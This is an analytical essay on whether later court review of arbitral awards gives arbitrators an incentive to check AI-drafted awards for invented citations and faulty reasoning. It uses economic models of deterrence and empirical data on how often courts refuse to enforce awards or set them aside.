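# Does the prospect of later review make people use AI carefully? Evidence from arbitration, compared with licensing and pre-approval

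## How review after the fact can shape conduct beforehand

Governments and courts can oversee the use of AI before or after the fact. Ex ante oversight takes place before the conduct or its effects, as when a regulator tests a product before letting the maker sell it. Under ex post oversight, people use AI as they think fit, and a court or regulator reviews the result later, usually because somebody has complained. Ex post oversight rests on the assumption that people will take care if they know their work may be checked later. In commercial arbitration, private individuals decide business disputes, and courts may afterwards cancel their decisions. It is a good place to examine this assumption because arbitrators work largely unsupervised and some of them now draft with AI.

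Suppose an arbitrator has heard a dispute and asked an AI tool to draft the legal part of her decision. The draft cites six earlier cases. The parties do not know that she used the tool, and no official will read the decision before she signs it. If the losing side complains, a court may examine the decision months later. Does that prospect make her look up the six cases?

A court may review an arbitrator's decision long after it is made. In the dispute behind the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the arbitrator held a half-day hearing on 7 July 2025 and issued his decision on 8 August. The losing side went to court in early November, and the judge annulled the decision on 22 April 2026 because it relied on authorities that did not exist. A court ruling more than eight months away can influence an arbitrator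 only if she expects the loser to find the fault and pay to pursue it, the law lets a court act on that type of fault, and she cares about the consequence. The last condition may not hold, because annulment takes the decision away from the party that won and harms the arbitrator mainly through her reputation and her chances of future appointments.

### From agreement to award

Arbitration starts with a contract in which two companies agree that an arbitrator will decide their disputes. The agreement is typically a clause in a larger commercial contract, made long before any dispute arises. According to the International Council for Commercial Arbitration's handbook for judges (ICCA, 2024), the clause lets either company bring a dispute to arbitrators and bars both from taking it to court instead.

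When a dispute arises, the parties appoint a single arbitrator or a panel, often of three. They may have written qualifications into the arbitration clause, such as an engineering degree or command of a language. If one side refuses to take part, an institution or a court can appoint an arbitrator in its place. In the Québec dispute, the contract limited the choice to a list of ten names.

The arbitrators then run the case much as they see fit. Many countries base their arbitration statutes on the Model Law, a template that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law issued in 1985. It requires arbitrators to treat the parties equally and to give each a full opportunity to present its case, but it lets them decide what evidence to admit and how much weight to give it. Some cases proceed on documents alone.

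An arbitration ends with the award, the arbitrator's binding decision. Under the Model Law, the award must be written and signed, and it must give reasons unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The arbitrator writes it in private, and Québec law, for example, requires arbitrators to keep their deliberations confidential. Outsiders therefore see least of the stage at which an AI tool can most affect the outcome.

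Courts can intervene at two points after that. First, the loser can ask a court at the seat, the arbitration's legal home, to set the award aside (also called annulment or, in the United States, vacatur). The Model Law, the US statute and the Québec code all give the loser only three months to do this. Second, if the loser does not pay, the winner can ask a court in a country where the loser has assets to enforce the award, and the loser can ask that court to refuse.

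A court's refusal to enforce an award applies only in that court's country, so the winner can try again wherever else the loser owns property. Setting an award aside usually prevents enforcement in other countries too, because it gives their courts a reason to refuse. French courts, however, have enforced awards that had been set aside, relying on French law, and ICCA gives other examples from the United States, England and the Netherlands.

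### What a court may look at

The New York Convention, which has 172 member states, governs the enforcement of arbitral awards abroad. Article III obliges each member state to treat foreign awards as binding and to enforce them, and Article V lists seven exceptions (Centre for International Law, *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, 1958). The loser has to prove any of the first five.

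The first ground on which a court may refuse to enforce an award is that a party lacked legal capacity or the arbitration agreement was invalid. The UK Supreme Court relied on this ground in 2021 because it saw no real prospect of a finding that the losing company had become a party to the arbitration clause. The second ground is that the loser did not receive proper notice or could not present its case. A Swedish court accepted this ground where the respondent had four days' notice of a hearing, over a weekend in the summer holidays. The third ground is that the arbitrators decided something the parties had not submitted to them, though the court can enforce the rest of the award if it can be separated from that decision.

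The fourth ground applies when the panel or procedure departed from what the parties agreed. In 1978 a court in Florence refused to enforce an award because two arbitrators had decided the case and the contract required three, even though English law, which applied at the seat, allowed two. The fifth covers awards that are not yet binding, or that a court at the seat has set aside or suspended.

The last two grounds protect the enforcing state, and its judges can raise them even if neither party does. One covers subjects that national law reserves for the courts, such as divorce or bankruptcy. The other is public policy, which most courts read very narrowly. American judges, for example, confine it to violations of the country's "most basic notions of morality and justice". A Berlin court used it to strike out a delay penalty of 180 per cent a year but enforced the rest of the award.

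A losing party that invokes any of these grounds faces a heavy burden, according to the practitioners' chapter *Grounds to Refuse Enforcement* (Fries, Molina and colleagues, 2024). The list is exhaustive, and courts interpret each ground narrowly. A procedural irregularity must be substantial and causally linked to the award (the materiality test). A party that doesn't object to a fault during the proceedings generally loses the right to raise it later. That rule probably matters less for AI drafting than for most faults, because the drafting happens after the hearing, when the parties have nothing to object to yet. Courts refused enforcement on Convention grounds in about one in ten of the cases reported in ICCA's yearbook.

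For awards made in the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act governs vacatur. Under section 9, in the U.S. Code's *Title 9—Arbitration* (2024), a court must confirm an award on request unless a court has vacated, modified or corrected it. Section 10 gives four grounds for vacatur:

- someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means;
- an arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt;
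- the arbitrators refused without good reason to postpone a hearing, refused to hear material evidence, or otherwise misbehaved in a way that prejudiced a party's rights;
- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or carried them out so badly that they produced no final and definite award.

Neither list allows a court to cancel an award because it is wrong. Courts generally do not conduct merits review of awards, which would examine whether the decision was right rather than whether the arbitrator made it properly. ICCA tells judges that they may not substitute their own decision even where the arbitrators made an error of fact or law. The main qualification concerns jurisdiction, where English courts, for instance, will examine afresh whether the parties ever agreed to arbitrate. In the Québec case, the claimants first argued that the arbitrator had misread the law on time limits, an error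 that would have cost them a claim they valued at about $1.2 million. The Quebec Superior Court answered that even an error of law on a matter of public policy is no ground for annulment, and that a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" decision stands. The claimants won on their second argument, about the invented authorities.

Wolters Kluwer's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?*, a post on the legal publisher's arbitration blog, identifies three grounds for refusing enforcement that AI drafting might trigger. A tool might introduce arguments that the parties never had the chance to answer; the arbitrator might breach an agreed rule against undisclosed AI use; or a court might decide that the lack of real deliberation violates public policy. The first ground looks weaker than the post suggests, because ICCA's list of failed objections includes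 a case in which the tribunal relied on a legal theory that neither side had argued. That case did not involve AI.

The loser may also struggle to prove how the arbitrator used AI, as the same post acknowledges. If the arbitrator does not disclose the tool, the loser sees only the finished text. Invented authorities (cases or articles that an AI tool cites but that do not exist) are easier to detect, because anyone with access to a legal database can search for them. A plausible paragraph that misunderstands the evidence is harder to detect, and even if the loser notices the mistake, the court will probably treat it as an error on the merits. An arbitrator who thinks only about the court therefore has good reason to check her citations but much less reason to check her reasoning.

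### Backstop review, licensing and pre-approval

The courts' role in arbitration is an example of backstop review, in which a court or regulator checks conduct only after the fact and only in some cases. Nobody needs permission to start, and most conduct is never reviewed. Backstop review can influence that conduct only if people anticipate that they might be reviewed.

Licensing requires a person or firm, such as a doctor or an airline, to get permission before operating, and the authority can withdraw that permission. Pre-approval applies to what they produce or decide, so each medicine, AI model or decision must pass a check before anyone uses it. The two often operate together. A licensed doctor, for example, may still prescribe only approved medicines. To license a firm, the authority must judge its general competence and character, whereas to pre-approve a model it must judge the model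 itself.

Arbitration once had a pre-approval step. Under the Geneva Convention of 1927, a winner who wanted to enforce an award abroad needed permission from a court in the country where the arbitrators had made it, and then a second ruling in the country of enforcement. The New York Convention abolished the first step and moved the burden of proof to the loser. Its drafters wanted awards to be easier to enforce abroad, and accepted that courts would examine fewer of them.

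The boundary between ex ante and ex post review is still not perfectly clean. For the arbitrator, an enforcement court acts ex post, because the award is finished. For a loser who has not paid, the same ruling comes before anyone seizes property. The court therefore reviews the arbitrator's conduct after it occurs but before it harms the loser, an advantage that few other backstop regimes have.

### Careful use, box-ticking and over-caution

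If the prospect of review does influence an arbitrator, she can respond in three ways. The first is careful use, which means checking AI output in ways that lower the rate of wrong or unfair results. She may look up and read the six cases, compare the draft with the evidence, and rewrite anything unsupported.

She may instead focus on what a reviewer can see. She adds a sentence to the award stating that she exercised independent judgment, or signs an institution's form on AI use, but leaves the draft unchanged. This is box-ticking, meaning that it does not change the rate of wrong or unfair results. The form may still be sensible. An arbitrator who reads the draft closely because she has to sign the form is using AI carefully, although the signature looks the same in both cases.

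Or she may give up the tool altogether, even for transcription and translation, where the risk to the award is small, and bill the parties for the extra weeks. This is over-caution, in which fear of review leads to precautions whose burden outweighs the risk they remove. A regime can produce all three responses at once, in different arbitrators or in the same one. Deleting every citation from an AI draft, for instance, removes the fault that a court is most likely to find but leaves the reasoning unchecked. Counting the arbitrators who have changed their habits does not distinguish between these responses, so a designer who wants to know whether later review works needs some measure of the results.

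### Why awards are a useful test, and where the comparison weakens

Since 1976 ICCA has published some 3,000 court decisions applying the Convention, so researchers can study how judges behave under a list of grounds that has not changed. The sanction is also clear, because the award either stands or does not. The losing party has a motive to look for faults, a copy of the reasons, and usually a lawyer who has followed the case from the start.

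It is less certain how often losers act on that motive. ICCA says that losers comply voluntarily with most awards. In its introduction to the guide in which Fries and colleagues appear, the publisher says that this used to be so, but that challenges "have become the norm". Neither gives a count, and the publisher has some interest in saying that challenges are common, because it sells a guide to challenging awards.

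Wolters Kluwer reports that in November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division openly began using AI to draft decisions in a pilot. The system learned from over 1,500 construction awards, and a human reviews its drafts.

The comparison with regulating AI developers is weaker in several respects. The harm from a bad award is normally limited to the sum in dispute. That sum can be enormous (a US court refused to enforce an $18 billion award made in Egypt), but the harm does not spread to people outside the dispute, whereas a fault in a widely used model can affect a great many people at once. A bad award also has an identifiable victim, who knows about the harm. Someone wrongly turned down for a loan or a job by an AI system may never learn that a system was involved, and then will not make the complaint that would start a review.

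Awards are reversible too. Section 10 lets an American court send a case back to the arbitrators if the deadline for the award has not passed, and the Model Law lets a court pause its proceedings so that the arbitrators can fix the defect. In Québec, the judge gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). The clinic lost time and legal fees, but it can argue its claim again. A regulator that steps in after an AI system has contributed to a death, or after a dangerous capability has become public, has no comparable remedy.

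These differences make arbitration a more favorable setting for later review than most AI development. If later review fails to make arbitrators check their drafts, a regulator has little reason to expect it to work better elsewhere, but success in arbitration would be weaker evidence that it can work for developers. Review of developers does have two advantages. A regulator can fine the developer directly, whereas annulment first harms a party that did nothing wrong. A regulator may also have the power to examine whether a system is safe, while courts decline to review the substance of awards.

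## Working out how strong the incentive is

An arbitrator who looks up six citations in an AI draft spends time on the check now. If she skips it, she saves that time but may face consequences months later. Economists who study crime have a standard way of comparing a certain gain now with an uncertain loss later.

### The condition for checking

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to get more out of it than out of any other use of their time. Suppose the offense brings in an income Y, the punishment is as bad as losing a sum f, and the probability of conviction is p. The expected benefit is then

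p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. Raising either p or f makes the offense less attractive. Becker meant the theory to cover traffic violations and tax evasion as well as serious crime, and it fits careless drafting fairly well after one adjustment. A burglar knows that he has committed a burglary, but an arbitrator who signs an unchecked draft does not know whether it contains an error. By checking, she lowers the chance that there is anything for the loser to find.

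Let q be the chance that the draft contains a serious error, d the chance that the loser notices it, r the chance that a loser who has noticed it brings a challenge, and s the chance that the court then acts. L is the loss that falls on the arbitrator personally if it does. If she signs without checking, her expected loss is q × d × r × s × L. A check costs her c and reduces q by an amount Δq. If she cares only about the average outcome, she gains from checking when

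c < Δq × d × r × s × L

Because the terms multiply, one very small term can make the whole incentive small, though in theory a large L can compensate. Becker points out that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can cut the probability of conviction, raise the punishment in proportion, and save on police and courts without weakening deterrence. Backstop review also seems to save money by reviewing people rarely, but it then needs a heavy sanction to compensate.

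Attitudes to risk alter the calculation somewhat. People who dislike risk respond more to a heavier punishment than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction. Becker reports a widespread view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction, which in his framework implies that they like risk. Arbitrators may well dislike risk, and if they do, a rare but severe sanction will influence them more than the simple condition suggests.

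### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that a check takes three hours at $500 an hour, so c is $1,500, and that it reduces the chance of a serious error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

| | Invented authority | Bad reasoning, real citations |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of a serious error (Δq) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Chance that the loser notices (d) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
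| Chance of a challenge (r) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the court acts (s) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All four multiplied | 0.009 | 0.00018 |
| Personal loss needed to justify the check (L) | about $167,000 | about $8.3 million |

The incentive to look for bad reasoning is 50 times weaker, because the loser is ten times less likely to notice it and the court is five times less likely to act. If the arbitrator earns $40,000 a case, she would have to lose a little over four appointments to reach the first threshold and more than 200 to reach the second, which is probably more cases than she will hear in her career.

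The table uses the same cost for both checks, but looking up citations takes much less time than retracing an argument. If an annulment would cost the arbitrator $100,000 in future work, removing the risk of invented authorities is worth $900 to her, or nearly two hours of her time. Looking up six cases in a legal database should take less than that. Removing the risk of bad reasoning is worth $18, or about two minutes. To find out whether the draft misunderstands a witness, she would have to go back to the evidence, which could take a day, far longer than the prospect of review alone would justify.

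The real gap is probably wider than 50, because r is unlikely to be the same in both columns. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell 2006) models losers who appeal only when they expect to gain more than the appeal costs. In the basic version, everyone knows the correct decision and the appeal court always imposes it. A decision-maker who prefers a different outcome can then depart from the correct decision by up to the cost of an appeal without being appealed. If the right award is $1 million and an appeal costs $100,000, the loser won't appeal any award between $900,000 and $1.1 million.

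The safe range grows when the court accepts only some challenges. If a challenge has a 50% chance of success, a loser facing the same $100,000 bill should challenge only an error that cost more than $200,000. If the chance is 10%, the error must have cost more than $1 million. Fewer losers will therefore challenge bad reasoning, even when they notice it.

Shavell's model also makes it harder to judge the incentive by counting challenges. In the basic version nobody appeals, because decision-makers can predict what would provoke an appeal and stop just short of it. If a regime has few challenges, the threat of review may therefore be very effective or very weak. Appeals occur when decision-makers are unsure what the loser will do, and the size of the penalty for being reversed matters only in that case.

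Shavell prefers appeals over random monitoring, in which an official inspects a sample of decisions, because litigants already know which decisions are bad and appeal only against those. This advantage depends on d, because a loser who cannot tell that the reasoning is faulty has no information to contribute, whereas a random inspection could still find the fault.

### Who pays for the check and who bears the loss

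Whether the arbitrator bears the cost of checking depends on how she is paid. According to *What Arbitrators Want*, an ACC Docket article by a full-time arbitrator and mediator, many arbitrators charge by the hour, while the International Chamber of Commerce bases fees on the amount in dispute and the American Arbitration Association offers flat-fee plans. An arbitrator on an hourly rate can bill the parties for three hours of checking, so c is close to zero for her, or negative if she has no other work waiting. On a flat fee, she is paid nothing extra for those hours. Arbitrators are therefore most tempted to accept an AI draft unchecked under the fee arrangements that parties choose to keep costs down.

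Most of the loss from an annulment falls on the parties, who have to pay for a second arbitration. Suppose a new hearing would cost them $200,000. In the example above, a check for invented authorities saves them $1,800 on average, so they would pay $1,500 for it. An arbitrator who stands to lose $100,000 saves only $900 on average and would not pay that much. The parties also suffer from errors that nobody finds, while the arbitrator loses nothing from them.

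Under section 29 of the *English Arbitration Act 1996* (Lexmea, 1996), an arbitrator is not liable for anything she does or fails to do in that role unless someone shows that she acted in bad faith. Signing an unchecked draft is careless, but carelessness alone is unlikely to amount to bad faith. It might be bad faith if she also falsely stated that she had checked the draft.

Parliament has since widened this protection. As The Law Society's *Changes to arbitration law in England and Wales* explains, a court that removes an arbitrator can no longer order her to pay the costs of the proceedings unless she acted in bad faith. She may still have to repay her fees, and she can be liable if she resigns unreasonably.

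The law elsewhere is broadly similar. Guzman (2000), in *Arbitrator Liability*, cites Ottoarndt Glossner's observation that most laws do not let a party sue an arbitrator over a wrong decision. Guzman proposes letting the losing party sue an arbitrator personally for ignoring a mandatory rule, meaning one the parties cannot contract out of, such as securities or antitrust law. The arbitrator would pass the expected cost on to the parties, who would then have less reason to write contracts that avoid the rule. A similar right to sue over unchecked AI drafts would raise L directly, but it would also encourage losing parties to sue over awards they merely dislike, and it could make arbitrators less independent.

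Without liability, an arbitrator's main personal risk is to her reputation. The arbitrator in ACC Docket writes that few people can judge whether a private award was correct, but a court's decision to annul it is public and shows everyone that she made a serious mistake in arbitration law, the one field in which she is supposed to be an expert. Arbitrators fear they will lose appointments because of this "scarlet letter". The article gives no figures for how many they lose, so L might be worth one case or many.

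Ginsburg, in *The Arbitrator as Agent*, explains why reputation is a poor guide to quality. Arbitrators do not have to publish their opinions, and the public usually learns how one performed only if somebody asks a court to vacate the award. Even a party that has used an arbitrator before may not be able to tell whether it won because the arbitrator was skilled or because she was lazy and it got lucky. If most errors never become public, arbitrators can lose business only over the few that do. Those are likely to include invented authorities, which are easy to describe in a judgment and embarrassing to explain to future clients.

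Arbitrators may not lose much work even after a public failure. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Market for Arbitrators and the Market for Lemons* (2020) reports that parties keep reappointing a fairly small group of well-known arbitrators, because newcomers struggle to get a first appointment and clients lack information about them. One annulment may do little harm to an established arbitrator with a full diary, but it may end the career of a newcomer, who has fewer cases in which to make a mistake.

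### When the standard is vague

The condition for checking treats s as a known number. In practice, an arbitrator has to guess how much checking a court will expect, because neither the New York Convention nor the Federal Arbitration Act mentions AI. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows that this kind of uncertainty can lead people to take too much care as well as too little. Calfee and Craswell wrote it as a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission and published the analysis in 1986 as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

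Their example is a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighboring fields. Let x be the level of risk that the railroad chooses and H(x) the expected harm to the farmers. The railroad does not know where a court will draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. F(x) is the probability that the court draws it below x, in which case the railroad pays for all the harm. Now take the socially best level of risk, x*, where the cost of slightly more care equals the harm that it would prevent. The railroad's net gain from taking slightly more risk than this is

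[1 − F(x*)] × H′(x*) − F′(x*) × H(x*)

where the prime marks a rate of change. The first term is the share of the extra harm that the railroad expects to get away with, and it encourages too little care. The second term arises because extra risk also makes it more likely that the railroad will be liable for the entire harm, and it encourages too much care. Either term can be larger, even if courts are as likely to err in one direction as in the other.

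An invented example shows both effects in arbitration. Suppose an arbitrator thinks a court is equally likely to require her to look up the citations in an AI draft, read every source in full, or redo the analysis without the tool. Suppose also that reading the sources is the sensible amount of care. The last two columns add the cost of each option to the penalty she expects, first with an expected penalty for falling short of $2,000 and then with one of $9,000.

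| What she does | Cost | Chance of falling short | Total at $2,000 | Total at $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 1 | $2,000 | $9,000 |
| Looks up the citations | $500 | 2/3 | $1,833 | $6,500 |
| Reads every source | $1,500 | 1/3 | $2,167 | $4,500 |
| Redoes the analysis | $4,000 | 0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

With the smaller penalty, she does best by looking up the citations and accepting the remaining risk, while with the larger one she does best by redoing everything. If the court had announced in advance that it expected her to read every source, she would have read them all in both cases, because $1,500 is less than either penalty.

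Calfee and Craswell also consider a fixed fine. This is closer to the arbitrator's position than to the railroad's, because an annulment damages her reputation by roughly the same amount whether the fault was large or small. Her incentive then depends on how sharply extra care reduces the chance of punishment. Extra care with citations reduces it a lot, but extra care with reasoning hardly reduces it, so the same arbitrator may check her citations three times and not check her reasoning at all.

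Calfee and Craswell find that the usual advice for setting fines when detection is rare, which is to divide the harm by the probability of punishment, works only in special cases. Under this rule, a regulator who catches one violation in ten charges ten times the harm. The rule works, for instance, when the penalty covers just the harm beyond what a compliant defendant would have caused. When violators must pay for all the harm, the right multiplier is smaller and sometimes less than one. The regulator could instead reduce the penalty for slight violations or change the standard.

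A clearer standard would help arbitrators even if it barely changed what they do. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that when the law becomes less certain, someone who has already chosen the best level of effort may adjust it only slightly, but suffers much more from the greater chance that a regulator will disapprove. They think this helps to explain why large companies will accept less favorable rules as long as they are clear.

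### Conscience, beliefs and the next appointment

The condition leaves out any wish to decide the case correctly. Becker allows for such a motive in a separate term for other influences, which includes a person's "law-abidingness", and suggests that education might increase it. For an arbitrator, let V be the amount she would give up to avoid signing an award with a serious error, even if nobody would ever find out. The condition becomes

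c < Δq × (d × r × s × L + V)

V does not shrink when detection is less likely. With the earlier figures, a V of about $16,700 justifies the $1,500 check even without court review, for both bad reasoning and invented authorities. If review were the only incentive, the arbitrator's personal loss would have to be 10 times V to justify checking for invented authorities and 500 times V for bad reasoning. The choice of arbitrator may therefore matter more than the prospect of review for errors that losers rarely notice.

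Judges who want correct outcomes may also work less hard when an appeal court can correct their mistakes, according to an argument by Chopard and colleagues that Feess and Sarel describe. This seems less likely in arbitration, where courts do not correct errors on the merits. The arbitrator in ACC Docket says the lack of an appeal makes arbitrators warier than judges of deciding a case without a full hearing.

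The condition also depends on the arbitrator's beliefs, which may be wrong. If she thinks her AI tool almost never invents a case, she may put Δq at 0.01 when it is 0.09. The citation check that was worth $900 then looks worth $100, and she may skip it. People also tend to overweight small risks, which would make her more likely to check. A regulator may be able to change these beliefs more easily than the facts, for example by publishing error rates for common tools or by telling arbitrators about each annulment.

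An arbitrator can also reduce her risk without checking anything, by explaining less. Some American courts have vacated awards for "manifest disregard", meaning that the arbitrator knew the law and ignored it. Ginsburg describes critics' complaint that this doctrine encourages arbitrators to explain less, so that judges have less to find fault with. An arbitrator who cuts her reasons lowers d without changing q. Where the parties are entitled to reasons, she cannot omit them, but she can keep them short and general.

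The most serious difficulty is that future appointments, the main source of L, do not depend only on accuracy. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy* (2023) describes the case in which one party arbitrates often and the other only once, which gives the arbitrator a reason to favor the party that might hire her again. The paper finds that giving each side a veto, an apparent remedy, can distort decisions too. Klement and Neeman, in *Private Selection and Arbitration Neutrality*, conclude that inexperienced arbitrators try to even up their record of wins for each side, because a lopsided record makes a veto more likely. An arbitrator who has recently decided three cases for employers may lean toward the employee in the fourth, whatever the evidence. If her AI draft favors the employee, she has one more reason not to check it closely.

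Klement and Neeman find that experienced arbitrators are less likely to do this, because their reputations depend less on each new case. That makes them more neutral, but the threat of a damaging annulment also influences them less.

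## Measuring how often courts refuse to enforce awards

The worked example assumed that a court would act on half of the challenges over invented authorities and a tenth of those over bad reasoning. Existing studies measure how often courts turn down awards in general, not these two shares, and their results range from about 3% to 38%. Most of the difference comes from how the researchers chose and counted their cases, so anyone who uses a figure without knowing where it came from could badly misjudge how often courts intervene.

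### Three sets of cases

The most complete count comes from the United States. In *Do National Courts Really Give Effect to 90% of All International Arbitral Awards?*, Drahozal, Childress and colleagues (2024) collected 960 petitions to confirm, enforce or vacate international awards between 2011 and 2019. They used federal court dockets, which list every case filed, including those that end without a written opinion. They excluded 127 cases that settled, 99 that the petitioner dropped and seven in which the court confirmed only part of the award. The losing party contested 383 of the remaining 727 petitions.

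Courts accepted a challenge on substantive grounds (those in the Federal Arbitration Act or the New York Convention) in 5.7% of the contested petitions and 3.3% of all 727, or about two dozen cases in nine years. If petitions dismissed on procedural grounds also count as refusals, the rates rise to 14.6% and 8.0%. But those dismissals can have nothing to do with the arbitrator's work, as when the court has no authority over the losing company. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to the arbitrator's incentive to be careful, although even they include cases where the parties had never validly agreed to arbitrate and the arbitrator may have drafted the award carefully.

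The refusal rate also varied with the seat of the arbitration. In contested cases, courts accepted substantive challenges to 10.8% of awards from foreign seats and 3.3% of awards from American seats. Drahozal and colleagues warn against reading this difference as bias against foreign awards, because the winners of those awards may have brought weaker petitions.

Alford, Baltag and colleagues (2022) covered far more countries in *Empirical Analysis of National Court Enforcement*. They analyzed every decision on an international commercial award from January 2010 to June 2020 in the Kluwer database, a commercial research service for lawyers. This gave them 504 applications to set an award aside and 553 to enforce one, from courts in 74 jurisdictions. Courts granted 23% of the applications to set aside and 73% of those to enforce, so the award failed in roughly a quarter of the cases.

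The same team reports in Wolters Kluwer's *Empirical Analysis of National Court Judgements in Commercial Arbitration* that the most common arguments were not the most successful. Losing parties invoked public policy in 44% of enforcement cases, and courts accepted that argument in 19% of those. In applications to set awards aside, the most successful argument was that a party had not been notified of an arbitrator's appointment. The grounds most relevant to AI drafting, public policy and a party's inability to present its case, usually failed. The US and Kluwer data both end before arbitrators could easily ask a chatbot to draft an award.

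The law firm Reed Smith worked with the legal publisher LexisNexis to compare leading seats in its *International Arbitration Report 2025* (2025). It found that 68 of 178 applications to the English courts between 2018 and 2024 succeeded (38%). In France, 17% of the 222 decisions it reviewed from June 2011 to the end of 2024 went against the award. The French figure counts decisions rather than awards, and one dispute can produce several decisions if the highest court sends it back. The Global Legal Post's *Successful challenges to arbitral awards remain low globally* gives the firm's results for other seats, including New York at 8%. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, which has its own courts, none of 11 applications succeeded.

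| Courts and period | Cases | Share in which the award failed |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, 2011–2019, contested petitions, substantive grounds | 383 | 5.7% |
| The same petitions, with procedural dismissals | 383 | 14.6% |
| 74 jurisdictions, 2010–2020, applications to set aside | 504 | 23% |
| England and Wales, 2018–2024 | 178 | 38% |
| France, 2011–2024 | 222 | 17% |
| United Arab Emirates, onshore courts | 92 | 11% |
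| Bahrain | 131 | 8% |

### Why the figures differ

Legal databases contain the cases that lawyers want to read. A judge who confirms an undisputed award may write only a few lines, which editors have little reason to collect. Of the 960 American petitions, 42.4% led to an opinion on Westlaw, the main US research service, and only 9.6% to one in the Kluwer database. *Challenging and Enforcing International Arbitral Awards in U.S. Federal Courts* (Drahozal, Childress and colleagues, 2024) gives this selectivity as its main objection to earlier studies. Alford's team accepts that its sample has an "inherent selectivity bias", because editors chose cases likely to interest arbitration specialists.

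Suppose courts decide 1,000 petitions to enforce awards and refuse 50 of them, a rate of 5%. A database includes 60% of the refusals, because they are interesting, and 10% of the other decisions. It then holds 30 refusals and 95 other decisions, so a researcher who counts them will find a refusal rate of 24%. This rate is wrong even though every case is coded correctly, and adding more years of the same database would not correct it.

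The English figures have a similar problem. Reed Smith found that half of the appeals under section 69 of the Arbitration Act, which allows appeals on points of law, succeeded. The Commercial Court reports success rates of 19.5% for 2022–23 and 19.2% for 2023–24. Reed Smith thinks most unreported challenges failed, and it also left out appeals that the court had refused permission to bring. Reported challenges to awards fell over the period, while the court's own statistics show challenges rising. A regulator that relied on published decisions could therefore wrongly conclude that complaints were falling.

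The refusal rate also depends on whether the researcher includes uncontested petitions and procedural dismissals. The American petitions alone yield four rates between 3.3% and 14.6%. All four are valid, but comparing one country's contested cases with another's full caseload would be meaningless.

All of these rates are calculated from cases that reached a court, and most awards never reach one. Reed Smith estimates that arbitrators seated in England issued between 700 and 1,000 awards in 2019, based partly on the 529 that the London Maritime Arbitrators Association recorded that year. It found challenges to only 24 awards and decisions from 2019, or about 3%. If 38% of those challenges succeeded, the courts upset nine awards, around 1% of the year's total. Including unreported challenges would raise the number of challenges, but probably wouldn't add many successful ones. So even in England,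 which has the highest refusal rate in the table, courts leave about 99% of awards undisturbed.

### Where the 90% figures come from

Arbitration specialists often say that courts enforce 90% of awards, and also that losers voluntarily comply with 90%. The two claims are easy to confuse, but enforcement rates describe only cases that someone took to court, whereas voluntary compliance means the loser paid without a court's involvement.

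Van den Berg's September 2008 note for the United Nations, *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, is a well-known source for the enforcement claim. He counted more than 1,400 court decisions in ICCA's yearbook and found that courts had granted enforcement in almost 90% of them. Editors select the decisions in this collection too, so it cannot establish the rate for all cases. In the American dockets, awards survived in 94.3% of contested cases if only substantive refusals count against them, and in 85.4% if procedural dismissals count too. These results fall on either side of 90%, which makes it a reasonable rough figure for US federal courts, but Drahozal and colleagues caution that rates may differ in state courts and abroad.

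The support for 90% voluntary compliance is weaker. It includes Queen Mary University of London's *International Arbitration* (2008), a survey of large companies that drew on 82 questionnaires and 47 interviews. The interviewees said losers honored more than 90% of awards. In the questionnaires, 84% of respondents said the other side had complied in more than 76% of their cases. Both figures rely on company lawyers' recollections, and only 29% of the arbitration institutions in the survey tracked what happened to their awards.

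The survey's breakdown of outcomes implies a lower figure. Out of every 100 cases, 32 settled before the arbitrators decided the dispute, 49 ended in an award that the loser obeyed, and 11 led to enforcement proceedings. The other eight involved litigation over a settlement or an award. Losers therefore complied with between 72% of awards (49 of 68, if all eight cases had reached an award) and 82% (49 of 60, if none had). This range is approximate because the survey sometimes describes the same percentages as shares of companies rather than cases.

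Later accounts overstated the result. An article on the legal news site Mondaq (2008) reported that only 11% of cases had needed enforcement proceedings and that the loser had complied voluntarily "in all other cases". This description counts every settlement as compliance with an award, including the 25% of cases that settled without one.

Rogers, Drahozal and colleagues (2025), in *Complying in the Shadow of the Award*, dismiss the 90% compliance figure as "armchair empiricism". They used International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) awards and court records to calculate that losers complied voluntarily with at most 74.2% of awards from American seats. They also found that losers often pay after the winner goes to court but before the court compels them.

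A winner has three years to ask a federal court to confirm an international award, but a court judgment can remain enforceable for five to ten years, so a winner may file even when it expects to be paid. This helps to explain why 570 of the 960 federal petitions were uncontested, including those that settled or that the petitioner dropped. If about a quarter of American awards reach court, as the ICC data suggest, and courts accept substantive challenges in 1.9% of the petitions they decide on awards from US seats, then courts reject roughly one award in 200. This estimate assumes that ICC awards are typical and that each award leads to only one petition.

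### How the rules of review change the rate

Courts upset more awards where the law lets them examine more. The English Arbitration Act provides three ways to challenge an award. According to Reed Smith, 50% of appeals under section 69 succeeded, compared with 28% of jurisdictional challenges under section 67 and 16% of complaints of serious irregularity under section 68. Section 69 is an unusual exception to the rule against merits review, and the parties can exclude it by agreement. It accounts for much of England's high overall rate.

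The 50% figure overstates how readily English judges find fault, because they have already removed many weak cases. Unless all the parties consent to an appeal, the court will normally hear it only if the decision looks obviously wrong, or if it raises a question of general public importance and is open to serious doubt. Section 68 is closer to the review an arbitrator faces in most countries. According to Reed Smith, the most common complaint under it is that the arbitrators decided the case, or the amount of damages, on a basis neither side had raised, which is one of the risks of AI drafting.

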